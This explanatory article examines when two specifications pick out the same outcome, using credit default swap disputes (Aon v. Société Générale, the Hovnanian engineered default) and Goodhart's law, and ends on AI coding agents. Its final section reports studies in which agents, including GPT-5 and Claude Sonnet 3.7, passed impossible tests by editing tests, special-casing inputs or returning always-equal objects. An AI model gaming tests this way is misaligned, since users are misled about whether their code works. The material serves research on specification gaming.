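# Verifying that two formal specifications pick out the same real-world outcome for an agent

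## What does it mean for two specifications to pick out the same outcome?

Two specifications pick out the same outcome if exactly the same events in the world would satisfy both. A *specification* is a condition, stated in words, logic or code, that each possible outcome either satisfies or does not. Examples include a contract clause that defines when a borrower has defaulted and a line of code that checks whether a robot has reached its charger. This matters for artificial agents (software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) because the person who sets the goal has one event in mind, while the agent works from text or code. If a *lookalike*, an event that only resembles the intended one, also satisfies the specification the agent works from, the agent may bring about the lookalike instead, and whoever checks its work may not notice.

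The problem is older than AI. Banks and investment funds trade contracts that pay out if a company defaults, and people on prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if, for instance, a given candidate wins. In both markets, two contracts that everyone thought covered the same event have settled differently. Logicians and programmers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a formal statement captures what its author meant. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1890s about how two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing.

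### Resolution functions and YES-regions

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, use a convenient notation for prediction markets. They start from a set Ω of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, and treat each contract as a *resolution function*, a rule that assigns yes or no to every outcome in Ω. The outcomes assigned yes make up the contract's *YES-region*, written f(A) for a contract A. These definitions don't depend on money, so the notation works equally well for a loan clause or an agent's goal.

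Two specifications A and B can then be related in four ways. Each example below compares a claim with "Donald Trump wins the 2024 US presidential election", and all but the last come from Gebele and Matthes.

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | f(A) and f(B) are the same set | "Donald Trump elected as next president in 2024" |
| Strict inclusion | One region lies wholly inside the other, which is larger | "Trump receives at least 300 Electoral College votes" |
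| Overlap | The regions share some outcomes, and each has others of its own | "Democrats win the 2024 U.S. Senate majority" |
| Exclusion | The regions share no outcome | "Kamala Harris wins the election" |

Gebele and Matthes call both overlap and exclusion "independent", which is an awkward word for exclusion because if one of two exclusive claims is true, the other must be false. The *disagreement region* of A and B is the set of outcomes on which they give different answers. Two specifications are equivalent when that region is empty.

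Strict inclusion is easy to mistake for equivalence, because every outcome that satisfies the narrower specification also satisfies the wider one. For example, suppose one contract pays one dollar if a Republican wins the 2028 presidential election, and another pays one dollar if J.D. Vance wins it. A trader who bets yes on the Republican and no on Vance collects at least a dollar whatever happens. Gebele and Matthes give the payoff as exactly one unit, which is correct except in the disagreement region. There, a Republican other than Vance wins, so both bets pay and the trader collects two dollars.

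A definite yes or no for every outcome is an idealisation, and Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, thought it a severe one for ordinary words. Some things are clearly trees, some clearly are not, and the line between clear and borderline cases is itself blurred. People who draft contracts deal with this by including thresholds, such as a sum of money or a number of days. Thresholds make the answers definite, but they don't ensure that the line is where the reader thinks it is.

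### A borrower with six possible fates

The *credit default swap* (CDS) is a contract built out of such thresholds, and it works much like insurance on a loan. A buyer pays a seller a regular premium. If the borrower named in the contract, the *reference entity*, defaults, the seller pays the buyer the difference between the face value of the debt and what the debt is then worth (Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel, *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, 2016). The contract lists the *credit events* that trigger this payment. Carruzzo and King's *Credit Derivatives*, a guide for lawyers, sets out the standard wording, which comes from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body. A failure to pay, for example, requires missed payments of at least $1 million and the end of any grace period, with three business days allowed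 where the debt's own terms give none. According to ISDA's *CDS Market Dynamics* (2026), CDS trading reached a record $41.8 trillion in 2025, about 93% of it in contracts on baskets of borrowers rather than single ones.

Suppose exactly one of six things will happen to a company with debts over the coming year, with the invented probabilities below. Definition A counts a failure to pay or a bankruptcy as default. Definition B also counts a debt exchange, in which lenders agree out of court to take new debt worth less than the old.

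| Fate of the borrower | Probability | Default under A? | Default under B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everything on time | 90.0% | no | no |
| Pays late, within the grace period | 4.0% | no | no |
| Gets a new owner, who repays its debts in full | 2.5% | no | no |
| Misses a payment of over $1 million and lets the grace period run out | 1.0% | yes | yes |
| Files for bankruptcy | 2.0% | yes | yes |
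| Makes a debt exchange with its lenders | 0.5% | no | yes |

The YES-region of A lies strictly inside that of B. The two definitions disagree on only one fate, the debt exchange, which has a probability of 0.5%. They therefore agree 99.5% of the time, but most of that agreement comes from years in which nothing went wrong. The probability of default is 3.0% under A and 3.5% under B, so a lender who uses definition B but buys protection written on A is uncovered in one default in seven (0.5/3.5).

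The lender could miss the difference between A and B by checking too few past cases. If an analyst looks up n cases, each following one borrower for one year with the same 0.5% chance that A and B give different answers, the chance that they agree in every case is 0.995ⁿ. That is 90% for 20 cases and 61% for 100. The analyst needs 598 cases before the chance drops below 5%.

Even this overstates how informative the record is. An analyst who can see which fates occurred, and sees no debt exchange among them, has learned nothing about whether B covers debt exchanges. The hypothesis that B is the definition in the table and the hypothesis that B is just A reworded imply the same answers on the other five fates. The wording of B doesn't affect what borrowers do in this example, so the recorded fates are equally likely under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, however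 long the record runs. Only a debt exchange or a careful reading of the clause can distinguish the two.

Both definitions have real counterparts. Credit default swaps on American companies normally don't list restructuring as a credit event. Carruzzo and King explain that these companies typically restructure in bankruptcy court, where the bankruptcy clause already covers them. An out-of-court debt exchange therefore doesn't normally trigger the swap. S&P Global Ratings (2025), a credit-rating agency, treats such an exchange as tantamount to default because investors receive less than the borrower originally promised.

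Distressed exchanges, as these deals are known, are no longer rare. Bedendo and colleagues examined 163 defaults by rated, non-financial American companies between January 2007 and June 2011 and found that 40% were distressed exchanges, a share they describe as unusually large and comparable only to a boom in the late 1980s. By 2024 the share was nearly 60% of 145 corporate defaults worldwide, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), and S&P Global Ratings (2026) reported in October 2026 that distressed exchanges still dominated. The samples differ, so the figures do not establish a clear trend. Still, an estimate of the odds of disagreement based on the quiet years in between would have been badly wrong, even though neither definition's treatment of exchanges had changed. The odds can also change because a party that profits from a disagreement deliberately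 causes one.

The claim that two specifications "agree" can have three strengths. *Agreement to date* means that they have given the same result for every outcome that has occurred so far. *Probable agreement* means that the disagreement region has a low probability, which always depends on someone's estimate and their assumptions about who will act and how. *Equivalence* means that the disagreement region is empty. Equivalence guarantees the two weaker kinds of agreement, but neither of them guarantees equivalence. Definitions A and B have probable agreement at the 99.5% level, and in many samples they would also have agreement to date.

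### Sense, reference and lookalikes

In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege drew a related distinction between an expression's *reference*, the thing it stands for, and its *sense*, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet someone can learn something from hearing that the morning star is the evening star, which nobody can from hearing that the morning star is the morning star. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces the idea's later development. Two specifications can likewise have the same YES-region with hardly a word in common, so different wording is weak evidence that they pick out different outcomes. Discovering that the regions are the same may take empirical investigation, as it did for Venus.

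But sameness of reference is too weak a test by itself. Frege took the reference of a whole sentence to be its truth value, so on his view any two true sentences have the same reference, whatever they are about. In 1947, Rudolf Carnap supplied a stronger test. He identified the meaning of an expression (its *intension*) with a function that gives what the expression applies to in each possible state of the world that a given language can describe. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures in the actual world but to different creatures in some other possible states, so their intensions differ. A resolution function is the same kind of function for a whole condition, and equivalence requires two such functions to match in every state, as Carnap's test does.

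The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* (2006) discusses the description "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky", which picks out Venus but might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus. An agent told to point a telescope at Venus and an agent told to point one at the brightest such object would behave identically unless that happened. Names work differently, on the account that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the old names for the evening and morning star, refer to the same planet in every possible situation in which it exists, but people had to discover this by observation. If Kripke is right, two specifications can be fully equivalent even though no reader could tell this from the texts.

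In a thought experiment, Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its English speakers call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes, so a visitor from Earth would at first mistake it for water. In 1750, about fifty years before scientists on either planet would have discovered the difference, an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth might share every thought and feeling about what they call water. Putnam argues that one would still be referring to H₂O and the other to XYZ, so what a word refers to does not depend only on what is in the speaker's head.

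Putnam argues that a person who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as this, and that science has to find out which liquids are the same. On this view, "water" excluded XYZ even in 1750, though one might object that the word then covered anything watery. Putnam's claim is about how speakers use such words, and the author of a specification need not accept it for every purpose. XYZ may satisfy someone who wants a drink, but it won't satisfy someone who wants hydrogen from the tank. Whether delivering XYZ is acceptable depends on the event the author intended, and "a tank of water" may leave that open.

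### Where a comparison of YES-regions breaks down

If both parties had the same complete list of outcomes and could see which one occurred, they would only need to compare the two specifications' answers for each outcome and later check what happened. Gebele and Matthes assume a shared list and perfect knowledge of each resolution function in their formal model, but say that they approximate both in practice.

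The parties may not have a complete list of outcomes, because new possibilities can arise later. Carnap's possible states came from a fixed language, so his list left out any state that the language could not express. He started from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had written of the possibilities open to an object: "A new possibility cannot be discovered later." In the CDS market, a new possibility emerged in early 2013, when the Dutch government nationalised SNS Bank and expropriated all its subordinated bonds, which rank behind other debts for repayment. The standard definitions, which dated from 2003, did not expressly cover a seizure of that kind, and Carruzzo and King report significant uncertainty in the market as a result. ISDA added "governmental intervention" as a new credit event in 2014, for financial companies outside the United States. Two contracts compared line by line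 in 2012 could have matched on every outcome anyone had thought to write down, but that would not have shown whether they treated a seizure like the one at SNS the same way.

A list can also be too coarse. After a debt exchange, the borrower in the table may pay its new, smaller debts on time. Someone whose records show only whether a company is paying what it currently owes would classify that fate as "pays everything on time". Definitions A and B look equivalent on the resulting list of five fates. An AI system can produce the same false match if its internal model of the world divides things up differently from its user's.

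The other obstacle is that nobody may be able to observe which outcome occurred, even when the list is complete and everyone accepts it. Suppose that two outcomes leave the same evidence, and that a specification assigns yes to one and no to the other. The resolution function is well defined, but no one can apply it. Two merchants in 1750 might sign one contract for a barrel of water and another for a barrel of anything that passes for water. They might even suspect that a second liquid existed and agree that the contracts differed over it. Even after opening the barrel, they could not have said whether it satisfied both contracts or only the looser one. Putnam describes a milder case, in which the pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which ordinary people cannot distinguish from aluminium. The merchants could settle that case by hiring a metallurgist, but no chemist in 1750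 could have told them which liquid was in the barrel.

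## Why did one default trigger a credit swap but not the swap that hedged it?

The two swaps named different borrowers. The first would pay out if a Philippine government agency failed to honour one particular bond, and the second if the Republic of the Philippines itself defaulted. Aon, an American insurance group, had sold the first swap and bought the second to protect itself. When the agency refused to pay in March 2000, Aon owed $10 million on the swap it had sold. It then spent nearly seven years trying to collect the same sum on the swap it had bought, but collected nothing.

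### One loan, two swaps

The contracts arose from a condominium project in Manila. The developer, Ecobel Land, wanted to borrow from Bear Stearns International, an arm of the American investment bank. Bear Stearns would lend only if someone guaranteed repayment, so Ecobel got the Government Service Insurance System (GSIS), a state pension fund, to issue a $10 million surety bond, which is a promise to pay if the borrower doesn't. Bear Stearns still faced the risk that GSIS wouldn't pay. It bought a $10 million swap from Aon on 4 February 1999 to cover that risk, according to *Aon Financial Products, Inc. v. Société Générale* (Sack, 2007), the appeals court opinion that ended the dispute. Five days later, Aon bought a swap for the same amount from the French bank Société Générale (SG) to reduce its own exposure.

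| | Swap Aon sold to Bear Stearns | Swap Aon bought from SG |
|---|---|---|
| Reference entity | GSIS | Republic of the Philippines |
| Reference obligation | GSIS's $10 million surety bond | A $500 million treasury bond due in 2008 |
| Debts that counted | The surety bond only | Any obligation of the Republic to pay money |
| Smallest missed payment that counted | Any amount | $5 million |
| Credit events | Failure to pay, "for whatever reason or cause" | Failure to pay, sovereign event, cross default, repudiation, restructuring |
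| Price | $425,000 | $328,000 |

A missed payment of $5 million on any of the Republic's debts, not just the treasury bond, would have been enough to trigger SG's swap. The treasury bond mattered mainly at settlement, because it determined what kind of bond Aon would have to hand over in exchange for its $10 million.

Some outcomes would trigger both swaps, but each swap could also be triggered without the other. GSIS could refuse to pay while the Republic paid all its debts, and the Republic could default on its treasury bonds while GSIS honoured the surety bond. Aon only needed every outcome that triggered the first swap to trigger the second too, so that SG would owe Aon money whenever Aon owed Bear Stearns. A single outcome that triggered the first swap but not the second could cost Aon the full $10 million.

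### The default of March 2000

That outcome resulted from a bad land title. According to the Philippine Supreme Court's decision in *Office of the Ombudsman v. Amalio A. Mallari* (Mendoza, 2014), GSIS discovered that the title to the main property securing the bond was spurious. GSIS cancelled the bond on 12 February 1999, eight days after Aon sold its swap and a week before Ecobel drew $9.3 million from Bear Stearns. The month before, two GSIS officials had certified that the bond was valid and that Ecobel could use it with Bear Stearns and Aon.

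The loan fell due on 7 March 2000 and Ecobel did not repay it. GSIS also refused to pay, saying that nobody had properly authorised the bond. The firms that had taken over Bear Stearns's rights, including Ursa Minor, then claimed the $10 million from Aon.

Aon replied that no credit event had occurred, because without a valid bond GSIS had no payment to miss. It asked a court in Illinois to settle everyone's rights, and on 22 March it wrote to SG to explain why it had named the bank in the suit. Aon argued that the two companies' interests were aligned, because if Aon owed nothing then SG owed nothing. It added, "If we lose, you will owe us." This second claim would hold only if every event that triggered the first swap also triggered the second.

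In July 2000 a federal district court in New York ruled against Aon in *Ursa Minor v. Aon*, finding that GSIS's refusal was a credit event under the first swap. The law firm Robins Kaplan (2009) explains that nothing in the contract made Aon's payment depend on the validity of the surety bond, and that Aon had waived any defence based on the bond's being illegal or invalid. The words "for whatever reason or cause" put even a justified refusal by GSIS inside the YES-region. Aon's appeal failed in the Second Circuit's *Ursa Minor Ltd. v. Aon Financial Products, Inc* (2001) because Aon had filed it too late, and the waiver would have defeated it anyway.

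### "Sovereign Event" and the word "condition"

Aon's claim against SG went well at first. In February 2005 another judge of the same district court, George Daniels, held that GSIS's default was a "Sovereign Event" under the second swap. Without the parts that had no bearing on the case, the clause covered

- a condition
- that results from an act or failure to act by the Philippine government or one of its agencies
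- and that causes a failure to honour an obligation relating to any obligation issued by the government.

Daniels thought it enough that GSIS's refusal to pay was an act of a government agency and had caused a failure to honour an obligation relating to the government. Aon linked the surety bond to the government by citing a 1951 statute under which the Republic guarantees GSIS's obligations.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the ruling in February 2007. Judge Sack, who wrote the opinion, objected that Daniels and Aon had both ignored the word "condition". As he read the clause, an act must create a condition, and that condition must cause a failure to pay. On Aon's account, GSIS's default on the surety bond had to be both the act that created the condition and the failure that the condition caused. Sack also considered whether the act might have been GSIS's letter denying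 liability. He accepted that the letter was an act, but said it had created no separate condition that led to the default. He took the clause to be about large-scale events. For example, a government might restructure its debts and cause a devaluation or a ban on sending dollars abroad, which would then cause defaults around the country.

This is a good argument, because on Aon's reading the word "condition" adds nothing to the clause. Other parts of the opinion are less convincing. Sack called the contract unambiguous, although a federal judge had just read the same clause the opposite way. He also allowed that GSIS's failure to pay might be a "failure to act", but denied that its decision not to pay was an act or a failure to act. It is hard to see what else the decision could be. The court never settled whether the surety bond "related to" an obligation of the government, because the word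 "condition" was enough to decide the point.

### Was GSIS's failure to pay the Republic's?

SG's swap also listed "Failure to Pay", the event that the *Ursa Minor* court had found under the first swap. Aon argued that this finding bound the later court. Sack replied that the phrase had different meanings in the two contracts, because each definition referred to that contract's own reference entity and obligations. Similarly, "my landlord has moved out" can be true when one tenant says it and false when another does.

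So Aon had to show that GSIS's failure to pay was also the Republic's. Its case can be put as two claims: GSIS is an agency of the Philippine government, and an agency of the government counts as the Republic.

Nobody disputed that GSIS was a government agency, but Aon's argument failed on the claim that an agency counts as the Republic. Aon relied on ISDA's standard definition of "Sovereign", which includes a state's agencies. However, the parties had named the reference entity as "Republic of Philippines", without using the word "Sovereign". They had expressly mentioned agencies in the Sovereign Event clause, where they wanted to include them. Sack noted that on Aon's reading, any swap that named a country would adopt the wider definition without using the term. He also considered Philippine law, under which, as Aon accepted, GSIS is a separate legal person that can sue and be sued. Being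 an agency of the government is therefore a relation between two separate bodies, and doesn't make GSIS's debts the government's.

The guarantee offered a way around this problem. SG's swap covered the Republic's obligations "as principal or surety", so a guarantee could count as the Republic's own debt even if GSIS was a separate body. Aon did not make this argument on appeal, but Sack considered it anyway and rejected it because of the dates. SG's swap ended on 31 March 2000, Aon sent its demand to the Republic on 3 April, and the Republic refused on 14 April. (The Philippine Supreme Court dates the demand to 5 April in *Alex M. Valencerina v. People of the Philippines* (Mendoza, 2014), but this does not change the result.) Even if the Republic owed the money, its refusal was a separate event from GSIS's and came two weeks after the swap ended.

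Sack's reasoning is open to question here too. The statute guarantees GSIS's obligations "when and as they shall become due", and the surety bond came due in early March, while the swap was still running. Sack did not explain why the Republic's failure to pay occurred only when it turned down Aon's demand. Even if the failure had been dated to March, GSIS denied that it owed anything, and a guarantee of its obligations arguably covers nothing if no obligation exists. The first swap avoided that problem with the words "for whatever reason or cause", which the definition of "Failure to Pay" in SG's swap did not include.

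Aon had also failed to give proper notice. The contract required an irrevocable notice that a credit event had occurred, but Aon's letter of 22 March claimed payment only if Aon lost to Bear Stearns.

Even if SG's swap had been triggered, it might have covered little of Aon's loss. It required physical settlement, so to collect $10 million Aon would have had to deliver dollar bonds issued or unconditionally guaranteed by the Republic, with a face value of $10 million. If such bonds had been trading at 90 cents on the dollar, Aon would have spent $9 million on them and recovered only $1 million of the $10 million it lost on the other swap. The district court had ordered SG to pay without any delivery of bonds, and the appeals court did not need to rule on that point.

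### What the difference in price shows

Aon charged Bear Stearns $425,000 and paid SG $328,000, keeping the $97,000 difference. The court's opinion mentions the two prices only in its account of the facts, although it also quotes a general remark by ISDA that parties hedge by trading risks at different prices. Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman's *Second Circuit Strictly Construes Credit Default Swap Contract* (2007), an article by the law firm that represented SG, overstates this when it reports that the court found the difference significant.

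The gap is still useful evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that each swap pays either $10 million or nothing, and that its price is the probability of a payout times $10 million. The prices then imply a 4.25% chance that the swap Aon sold would trigger (call this event A) and a 3.28% chance that the swap it bought would trigger (B). The outcomes in which both trigger cancel out of the difference, so

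P(A) − P(B) = P(A only) − P(B only) = 0.97%.

The chance that Aon would have to pay and could not collect, P(A only), must therefore be at least 0.97%. If the second swap had covered everything the first did, it should have cost at least as much. Aon paid less for protection than it charged, so it should have asked whether it had kept some of the risk.

Real prices reflect not only probabilities but also the seller's profit, the buyer's doubts about whether the seller can pay, and the value that can be recovered from the defaulted debt. Even if a dealer passed on exactly the same risk, a markup would create a gap between the two prices. The $97,000 gap was therefore a reason to compare the clauses, but it could not prove that they differed.

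Equal prices would have proved even less, because they would imply only that P(A only) and P(B only) were equal, and both could still be large. If there is a 3% chance that GSIS alone defaults, a 3% chance that the Republic alone does, and a 1% chance that both do, each swap has a 4% chance of triggering and a fair price of $400,000. But the swap on the Republic would pay in only a quarter of the cases in which Aon had to pay on GSIS.

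### Did the parties intend a hedge?

Aon clearly meant to protect itself against its deal with Bear Stearns. It bought SG's swap five days after selling its own, for the same amount, and Sack wrote that it did so to reduce its risk. The district court went further and found that both parties had clearly intended SG to pay if Aon became liable to Bear Stearns. *Documentation risk in credit default swaps* (Griffiths and Drake, 2010) likewise describes a company that believed it had hedged its position but was left exposed by errors in the documents.

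ISDA, whose standard forms both swaps used, supported SG as an outside party. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae in Support of the Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2006), ISDA argued that the court should look for the parties' intentions only in the contract between them. SG was not a party to the Bear Stearns swap, and its own contract mentioned neither GSIS nor the surety bond. According to ISDA, Aon had assumed that GSIS and the Republic were unlikely to default separately, and Aon bore the risk of being wrong. ISDA argued that if courts read two such contracts together, every seller of protection would be guaranteeing its customers' guesses about which defaults would happen together. ISDA had an interest in courts enforcing its forms as written, and it took no position on whether a credit event had occurred.

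ISDA's argument is stronger. The evidence for a hedge mostly shows what Aon wanted, and Aon could have wanted full protection but bought only part of it. SG priced the risk described in its own contract. If Aon had asked it to cover GSIS's refusal to pay "for whatever reason or cause", SG might have charged more or declined.

Aon had some reason for its assumption. Ecobel had applied for its financing during the Asian financial crisis, and a crisis severe enough to stop the Republic from paying its debts could easily have stopped GSIS from paying too. The two swaps would probably have agreed in a national crisis, but GSIS refused to pay because of problems with one bond, which had no bearing on the Republic's finances. Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman report that the market price of Philippine government debt did not change.

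This danger is generally called basis risk, which *Hazardous Hedging* (Fletcher, 2014) defines as the risk that a derivative may not move in tandem with the losses it is meant to offset. Disputes over the wording of swaps were also common at the time. In Asset Securitization Report's *Court ruling highlights CDS confusion*, the consultant Janet Tavakoli estimated that such disputes had arisen over as many as 40% of the reference entities that had defaulted since the market began. Most went to arbitration, so they set no precedent that could have warned Aon.

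## What happens when someone brings about the defined event on purpose?

The gap between Aon's two swaps arose by accident, from a bad land title. In 2017 GSO Capital Partners, Blackstone's credit arm, set out to create a similar gap on purpose. It offered the American housebuilder Hovnanian cheap financing if Hovnanian would miss an interest payment, so that credit default swaps on its debt would pay out. The missed payment would fit the definition of a default, even though Hovnanian could easily afford it and no outside lender would go unpaid.

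### Cheap money for a missed payment

Hovnanian had lost heavily when the housing market collapsed, and by 2017 it needed to replace two sets of notes due in 2019, one paying 7% interest and the other 8%. The terms of its other debts stopped it from repaying most of these notes in cash, and few lenders were interested in refinancing them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P.* (2018) that in February 2017 Ryan Mollett, a senior managing director at GSO, began to design a loan that would draw on profits from the swap market. He went through Hovnanian's debt documents to see whether a default could be large enough to trigger the swaps but too small to let its other lenders demand early repayment.

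Hovnanian announced the deal on 28 December 2017. It had four parts:

1. GSO and other holders would exchange up to $185 million of the 8% notes for new notes, and GSO would lend Hovnanian money at 5% to pay off the 7% notes.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary called Sunrise would buy $26 million of the 8% notes.
3. Hovnanian would promise not to pay Sunrise the interest due on 1 May 2018, while paying every other holder as usual.
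4. Some of the new notes would have such poor terms that they would trade far below face value.

Half a year's interest on $26 million at 8% is $1.04 million, slightly over the $1 million needed to trigger the swaps. A $25 million holding would have been just enough.

The fourth part mattered as much as the third, because the missed payment alone would have earned GSO almost nothing. A swap's payout depends on the price of the borrower's cheapest eligible bond. The law firm K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) reports that Hovnanian's other debt was trading at or above face value, which would have left nothing to pay. The new notes paid only 5% and ran until 2040, and some observers expected them to trade at 50 cents on the dollar. Holders would accept them because they came in a package with notes paying 13%.

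GSO held $333 million of protection, according to K&L Gates. It would have collected about $166 million at 50 cents on the dollar. The hedge fund Solus, which had sold $260.5 million of protection, would have owed about $130 million. GSO factored its expected swap profits into its loan terms, so the sellers of protection would in effect have subsidised Hovnanian's loan.

Mollett's plan had precedents. In 2013 GSO helped refinance Codere, a Spanish gambling company, which then paid its bondholders their interest, but shortly after the grace period had ended, and the delay triggered the swaps. In December 2016 the radio company iHeartCommunications repaid the outside holders of a maturing bond but not a subsidiary that held some of it. iHeart did this for its own reasons, related to its other debts, but the missed payment was also a credit event, and it inspired Mollett.

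### The lawsuit and the settlement

Solus sued on 11 January 2018, alleging market manipulation and misleading disclosures, and asked the court to stop the deal. Solus had itself already tried to influence the outcome. While Hovnanian was looking for lenders, Solus had offered it a below-market loan on the unusual condition that Hovnanian would be in default to Solus if any missed payment counted as a credit event. Hovnanian was not a party to any of the swaps, and it took GSO's better offer.

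On 29 January, Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to block the deal, without deciding whether it was lawful. An injunction required harm that money could not repair, and Solus's losses would be easy to calculate and compensate. Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA, testified for Solus that the market needed a bright-line rule, and that excluding engineered defaults would mean examining borrowers' intentions. Swain accepted his evidence that traders assume borrowers will try to avoid default, but she thought ISDA could address the problem by changing its definitions.

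The next pressure came from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American derivatives regulator. On 24 April, three of its staff divisions issued the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018), which warned that such events "may constitute market manipulation" but named no company. Hovnanian withheld the payment on 1 May as promised, but on 30 May Solus announced a settlement. GSO let Hovnanian pay Sunrise after all, which it did that day, and Hovnanian kept its cheap financing. No credit event occurred, according to *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020), a briefing by another law firm, Clifford Chance.

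No court ruled on whether GSO had done anything wrong, and GSO had a reasonable defence. The planned default met the definition as written, Solus was a professional investor, and the iHeart case had shown a year earlier that failing to pay a subsidiary could count as a default. K&L Gates, however, compare the swap market to property insurance, which insurers could not price if owners could freely destroy their buildings and claim the money. Even if the contract entitled GSO to its payout, few people would have sold protection at the old price if they had expected buyers to arrange defaults.

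Hovnanian was not an isolated case. The legal article *CFTC Scrutiny Of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events* reports that the CFTC had seen 14 instances of opportunistic strategies in two and a half years. The heads of two American regulators and one British regulator complained in their *Joint Statement on Opportunistic Strategies in the Credit Derivatives Market* (SEC, 2019) that such strategies were continuing.

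### The credit deterioration requirement

ISDA responded by adding a condition to its definition of a failure to pay. Under its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019), a missed payment counts only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition of the Reference Entity". The change took effect in January 2020 for swaps on companies, but not for swaps on governments. Clifford Chance reports that more than 1,300 parties signed up to apply it to their existing contracts.

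A company that is in poor financial shape when it misses a payment meets the requirement only if one caused the other. The words "result in" cover a company that misses a payment through a technical or administrative mistake and gets into financial trouble because of it.

ISDA also published guidance for the Determinations Committee, the industry panel that rules on credit events. The guidance lists signs that a missed payment should not count as a credit event, and Hovnanian's plan showed nearly all of them. Hovnanian had agreed to default to benefit a buyer of protection, and it was issuing new debt likely to be the cheapest available at settlement. It had enough money to pay, the default would not have let its other lenders demand early repayment, and the only unpaid creditor was an affiliate. No single sign is decisive, and the committee must weigh them against signs of real distress,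 such as a failure to refinance.

A second change dealt with artificially cheap bonds. Suppose a company issues a bond with a face value of $100 for $50. Under the old terms, a buyer with $100 of protection could settle against that bond and gain $50. Under the new terms, the bond counts as only about $50 of debt when it is new, so the buyer would need two of them, worth $100 together, and would gain nothing. For bonds issued in an exchange, however, ISDA sets the issue price by the amount of old debt given up, whatever the market value. A one-for-one exchange into a single low-interest bond would therefore still count at its full face value.

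Some deliberate defaults can still meet the requirement. Lenders who hold protection may refuse to rescue a company if the rescue would make their swaps worthless. If the company would otherwise probably go bankrupt, the guidance allows it to agree to miss a payment so that these lenders can collect on their swaps and then support the restructuring. A secret arrangement might also succeed, because the committee has no duty to investigate and may presume that a default meets the requirement if nothing suggests otherwise. A deliberate default that seriously damaged the borrower would fit the words "result in", although the committee could treat the arrangement as a reason against accepting the default. The requirement does not cover deals that *prevent* a credit event, such as the loan that Solus offered.

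Adding a condition can only shrink the YES-region, so the amendment may also exclude defaults that nobody arranged, as ISDA acknowledges. A company that refused to pay because it thought a bond was invalid, as GSIS did in the Aon case, might be an example, though under the guidance the committee may presume that some legal excuses of this kind stem from financial trouble.

### From one chance in a hundred to near certainty

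Suppose that two definitions of default give different answers in one year out of 100, so that their disagreement region has a probability of 0.01. The estimate comes from years in which nobody was trying to cause a disagreement. Let *q* be the probability that someone now has the means to cause one and would profit by it. If such a person always succeeds, then

P(disagreement) = (1 − *q*) × 0.01 + *q*.

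With *q* = 0 this is still 1%. It rises to 10.9% with *q* = 0.1 and to 100% with *q* = 1, at which point the original estimate no longer matters.

Whether anyone would profit from causing the event depends on the cost. GSO had to pay for its protection and give Hovnanian generous terms, but the default itself cost almost nothing because the $1.04 million stayed within the Hovnanian group. That cost didn't depend on how much protection GSO held, while the payout grew with every extra dollar of protection. An event that is cheap to cause is therefore most likely to be caused on purpose when people can place large bets on it.

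An agent that doesn't know how to cause a disagreement can search for a way. Suppose it considers *n* independent plans, each with a 1% chance of leading to a disagreement, and carries out the one that scores highest on its objective. If plans that lead to a disagreement always score higher than the others, the chance that it chooses one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100, 95% for 300 and over 99.9% for 1,000. An agent can also cause a disagreement without aiming for one. If a lookalike satisfies the specification using fewer resources than the intended event does, an agent that minimises its resource use will choose the lookalike.

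This reasoning fails if nobody can reach the disagreement region. If the definitions disagree only after an earthquake, the probability stays at 0.01 however much money is at stake. It also fails if the region is empty, because no search can find anything there.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a looser form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the swap market, missed payments were a good sign of financial trouble because companies tried hard to avoid them, but GSO paid Hovnanian to stop trying. In AI training, a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *SpecBench* (2026) recounts a similar result from 2022, when Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy is "unhackable", meaning that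 improving it can never make the real goal worse off.

### When "the tests pass" stands for "the program works"

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An AI coding agent can usually see whether the tests pass, but its user wants a program that works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tasks in which an agent cannot both pass the tests and write a program that works.

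The researchers started with 103 programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench collection and 349 real problems in Python projects from SWE-bench. They then had a language model alter the tests in two ways. In the *one-off* version, it changed one expected answer so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the *conflicting* version, it added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the known correct solution failed the altered tests. They told the agents to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, and they counted every pass as cheating.

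Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. When one test required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often a function had run so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time.

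Two studies from November 2026 repeated the experiment on newer models. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the LiveCodeBench ones.

| Study | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
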